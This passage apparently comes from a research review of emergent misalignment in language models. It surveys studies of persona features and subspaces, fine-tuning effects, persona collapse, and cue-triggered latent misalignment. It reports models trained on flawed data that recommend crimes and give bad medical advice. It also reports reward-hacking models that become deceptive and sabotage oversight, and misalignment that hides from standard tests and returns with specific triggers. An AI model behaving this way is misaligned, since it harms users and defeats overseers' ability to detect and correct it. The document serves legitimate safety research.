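Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which is a dictionary of features like a crosscoder's but fitted to the activations of only one model. They fitted it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared how strongly its 2.1 million features activated before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They then steered with the 1,000 features whose activation had grown most to see which ones affected behaviour.

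The most effective feature was called the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

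Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes the flawed training answers more probable, which lowers the training error. But that character also has views on money, power and people, which then influence the model's answers on other subjects.

The feature's link to pretraining is a correlation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined that link further in four open models. They found features that could produce misalignment and searched a million web documents for the texts that most activated those features. These were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-answer pairs that a language model wrote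 from the same content did.

Training on the villain's answers had a much larger effect than training on text about villains. This may be because the pairs presented the villain's words as the assistant's own. The model-generated wording could also be responsible, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that had changed most in tuning. The random features produced misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen for their meaning, so the misalignment from the chosen features was not a general effect of disturbing the model. However, only a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment.

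The toxic persona feature could sometimes reveal a problem before the model's answers did. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This is encouraging for detection, but an unknown problem would be harder to find, because Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had chosen the feature because it controlled that misbehaviour.

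### A subspace found before the harmful tuning

Wang and colleagues identified their feature by looking at models that had already become misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a persona structure in Qwen2.5-14B's ordinary assistant version, before any harmful fine-tuning.

The model first generated a response under a neutral instruction. It was then given that response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the instruction described the speaker. Nadaf collected many such differences for each of four subjects and kept the four directions that captured most of their variation.

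This gave one four-dimensional subspace per subject, in an activation space of 5,120 dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four persona subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with about 0.0008 (4/5,120) for two random subspaces of this size. About 82% of the shared persona structure lay outside the structure shared by differences in writing style, so tone alone didn't explain the overlap.

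Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the removal is

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

which is the deletion used in amnesic probing, extended from one direction to several. In other experiments, Nadaf blocked the same subspace only in the weight updates, or added it to the activations of the untuned model. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

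| Experiment | No intervention | Persona subspace | Random subspace or direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed from activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Blocked in weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | Not reported |
| Added to the untuned model's activations | 0.0% | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment |

The last row is good evidence that the untuned assistant already contained something that could produce broad misalignment. The first row suggests that fine-tuning depended on it. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. Nadaf can't rule out that the intervention removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, or even any character at all.

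The random control in the first row is also weaker than it looks, because it matched the persona subspace's number of dimensions but not necessarily its share of the model's activity. Deleting four directions that a model hardly uses should change little.

Once the model was misaligned, the subspace mattered less. Removing it only while the model answered eliminated 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also edited the weights to suppress the persona, but injecting the same small dose as before brought the misalignment back. About 97% of the persona signal had re-formed in the space the edit was meant to clear.

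"Pre-existing" here means only that the structure existed before the harmful tuning. Nadaf didn't test a base model, so assistant training could have created or sharpened it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, offer some evidence that at least part of the structure formed during pretraining. They took a misalignment direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another version that shared only its pretraining. The effect was small. The second version gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

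### When tuning recruits the persona

The same flawed data can have different effects depending on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter, and using full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters. With LoRA, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The difference remained when both methods used the same software and learning rate, though in one of five repetitions LoRA had no effect either.

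They think the persona acts as a shortcut. A small adapter may have too little capacity to learn precisely how to write insecure code, so it strengthens a malicious character that would write such code anyway. Full fine-tuning can learn the narrow skill separately. In line with this, the smallest adapter they tried produced misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and one 64 times larger did so 1.3% of the time. But in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the rate was about 2% or lower for every adapter size, so the pattern may not generalise.

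Full fine-tuning isn't a reliable safeguard. When Drake and Eberstadt used it to train the 32-billion-parameter model on openly harmful medical advice, about 22% of the model's answers were misaligned. In a set of repeated runs, steering the model away from the persona during training raised the rate from about 19% to 28%, while steering with random directions did not raise it. Nadaf's intervention removed the persona signal, whereas this one subtracted a fixed amount, which the optimiser may have offset.

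The evidence is also mixed on how much different misaligned models have in common. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five attention heads ranked most important were in the same places in every fine-tuned model tested. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 in an OLMo model, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

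Li and colleagues favour a simpler explanation based on distance. Before tuning, they measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from the average for the harmful training prompts. After tuning, prompts farther from that average got less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each combination, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker.

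A model that was only told to act evil didn't show this pattern, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to switch the model entirely to an evil character. This is compatible with recruitment if the training makes the character more likely to appear on some prompts than on others.

### Damage to the model's characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. An undamaged model can play a tour guide who moderately respects authority and a soldier who respects it a great deal. A damaged model might give extreme answers as both characters, and different answers when asked again.

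Four large models played 100 characters and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per question. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 48% for a version trained on secure code and 73% for one trained on insecure code. On a personality questionnaire, the corresponding figures were 30% for the original, 27% for the secure-code version and 60% for the insecure-code version.

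The answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measured this with

R = 1 / average standard deviation across repeated answers

R fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code, meaning about four times as much variation, and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, meaning two and a half times as much. Most of the instability therefore comes with fine-tuning on code of either kind, and only the extra instability after insecure code can explain why it causes misalignment.

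A general loss of ability seems unlikely to explain the difference. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task that required the same answer format.

To look inside one model, Qwen3-235B, they recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated how many directions carried the differences between them. If λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i, the measure is

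(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The measure is 4 when variation is equal along four directions, and about 1.06 when 97% of the variation lies along one of them and 1% along each of the others. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would not change the measure, so a fall indicates that the characters have changed relative to one another.

In the final layer, the measure fell 10.5% from its level in the original model after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two kinds of code was only half a point. Each kind had only one training run, and both runs left Qwen3 much less coherent. Its average coherence on open questions fell from 99 to 46 after secure code and to 51 after insecure code. The internal evidence for collapse is therefore quite weak, and the questionnaire results are more convincing.

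### What would separate the two accounts

Recruitment and collapse can happen together, as Costa and Vicente acknowledge. The dispute is mainly over whether the collapse helps cause the misalignment or only accompanies it.

A proposed experiment would repeat the harmful fine-tuning with an added objective that keeps each character's questionnaire answers close to the original model's. If the assistant still became misaligned while new characters remained distinct and consistent, recruitment could occur without collapse. If the assistant stayed aligned, collapse might be necessary for recruitment, although the added objective could also have blocked recruitment directly.

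Nadaf's method would allow the reverse test, in which researchers could remove the persona subspace during fine-tuning and then give the model the questionnaires. If the model gave no misaligned answers but its characters were still extreme and inconsistent, the damage would be a side effect. If removing the subspace also preserved the characters, the two changes would probably have a common source.

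Existing evidence favours recruitment as the reason bad behaviour spreads. Nadaf produced misalignment by adding a vector to an otherwise unchanged model, so misalignment doesn't require damaged weights. Misaligned models also recover quickly. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with a similar amount of good health advice. A model that had lost its ability to represent characters would presumably need more training than that to recover, but no one has given the questionnaires to a recovered model.

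Recruitment doesn't easily explain another of Costa and Vicente's results. When the original models played toxic characters, their scores for care and fairness fell. The misaligned models, answering as themselves, mostly scored high on every moral concern, including those two. They don't closely resemble the toxic characters that Costa and Vicente tested, so selecting one of those characters can't fully explain their behaviour.

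### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Quick recovery on the standard test can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful answers. After the full 10,000, it almost never gave a misaligned answer to the eight standard questions, and it scored about as well as the original model on a truthfulness test.

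They then asked the same eight questions but told the model to put its answer inside a Python template, as in the original coding data. The model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the template. With 100 answers to each question from each of three training runs, that is roughly ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, compared with one without the template.

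In this report's terms, the ordinary training suppressed the misalignment but didn't fully erase it. Some effect of the insecure code survived, though ordinary questions rarely revealed it. The template alone doesn't explain the result, because an untuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same template. The behaviour also returned without any retraining, so retraining can't have taught it afresh.

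The surviving effect was very small. In Betley and colleagues' original experiment, cues from the coding data had raised the rate from 20% to 65%, so the later training probably removed most of the tendency even where it could still appear. In one GPT-4o checkpoint that Dubiński and colleagues examined more closely, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. Such rare failures are still easy to miss, because at a rate of 0.41%, a tester who knew about the template and collected 100 answers would see no misaligned ones about two times in three.

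Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid much more misalignment. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test but 22.3% of the time with the Python template. Another dataset mixed ordinary recipes with poisonous ones, and the poisonous recipes were always for fish. When they made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

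Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit flawed data either by changing its general behaviour or by learning to behave badly when certain cues appear. Ordinary examples correct the general behaviour but do little to correct the cued behaviour, because they contain few of the cues. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' finding that harmful answers cluster around prompts that resemble the training data.

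The same problem affects the educational control that made intent seem important. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes passed the standard test, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%. An innocent explanation in the training data can therefore confine the misalignment to certain prompts instead of preventing it.

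Developers sometimes add such explanations on purpose. In inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, so that the model won't adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious assistant. The model behaved well without any instruction, but several instructions, including one to be truthful, could bring the misalignment back. In another experiment, even an instruction that meant the opposite of the training instruction worked as a trigger, so the triggers are hard to guess.

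Most of these experiments use small, artificial datasets, but Dubiński and colleagues describe a case in which models trained by Anthropic researchers learned to cheat for reward in realistic coding environments and became misaligned as a result. After later safety training, the models no longer showed this misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when they worked as agents.

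### Three senses of latent misalignment

Claims that a model is "secretly misaligned" can mean three different things, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Sense | What would show it | Evidence from these experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model represents a bad character | Features or directions for such a character in a well-behaved model | Good |
| The model is disposed to act as one | Bad behaviour on prompts that don't ask for it | Good, but often rare or limited to certain cues |
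| The model pursues a hidden goal | The same aim across different situations, with attempts to conceal it | Not shown |

GPT-4o before the harmful tuning illustrates the first sense. It had a feature for toxic characters but gave no misaligned answers on the standard test. Researchers could produce such answers by steering, but that shows only what the feature can do when someone strengthens it. Having the feature doesn't make a model misaligned, any more than knowing what deception is does.

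After training on insecure code, GPT-4o showed misaligned behaviour in response to ordinary questions, so its misaligned disposition was not latent. After further training on 10,000 ordinary examples, the remaining disposition seldom appeared without a cue from the coding data, which fits this report's definition of latent misalignment.

Showing that a model has a hidden goal would take considerably more evidence. The misaligned models recommended crimes, insulted people and gave bad medical advice, but these behaviours don't show one consistent aim. The fish-recipe model behaved well on ordinary questions because they lacked the cue, and nothing suggests that it was trying to pass a test. The nearest result comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained models to cheat on real coding problems. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet scored 0% on the main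 misalignment test. This is worrying, but a model can tend to deceive without having a lasting goal.

The "sleeper agents" described earlier show that harmful behaviour tied to a trigger can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. But their developers planted the behaviour, so these models don't show that narrow flawed data produces a hidden goal on its own.

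Misaligned models, surprisingly, often describe themselves as misaligned. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked GPT-4.1 models questions such as whether they were good or evil, or harmless or harmful. On a scale where 1 is the worst, the average self-rating was 0.04 before harmful tuning, 0.53 after it and 0.19 after realignment.

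Vaugrante and colleagues interpret this as self-awareness, but some of the models had been trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Such a model might call itself harmful because that is the wrong answer. This objection applies less to the models trained on insecure code, which also rated themselves as more harmful than before, though the increase was smaller. On either interpretation, the misaligned models could still tell harmful from harmless, so their behaviour had changed without their losing that concept.

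A model needs this concept to behave well. It has to recognise a poisonous ingredient to leave it out of a recipe, and a scam to warn someone about it. The toxic persona feature was strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), particularly those that ask the model to adopt a character. The feature may therefore help a model detect jailbreaks, though no one has tested this.

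Nadaf found a related drawback when trying to prevent misalignment by limiting where fine-tuning could change the weights. The limit slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but the model's score for portraying a competent bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. With a similar limit on random directions, the score was 9.56. A safety teacher or a novelist might well want a model to have this ability, and losing it could also make the model worse at predicting what a malicious person would do.
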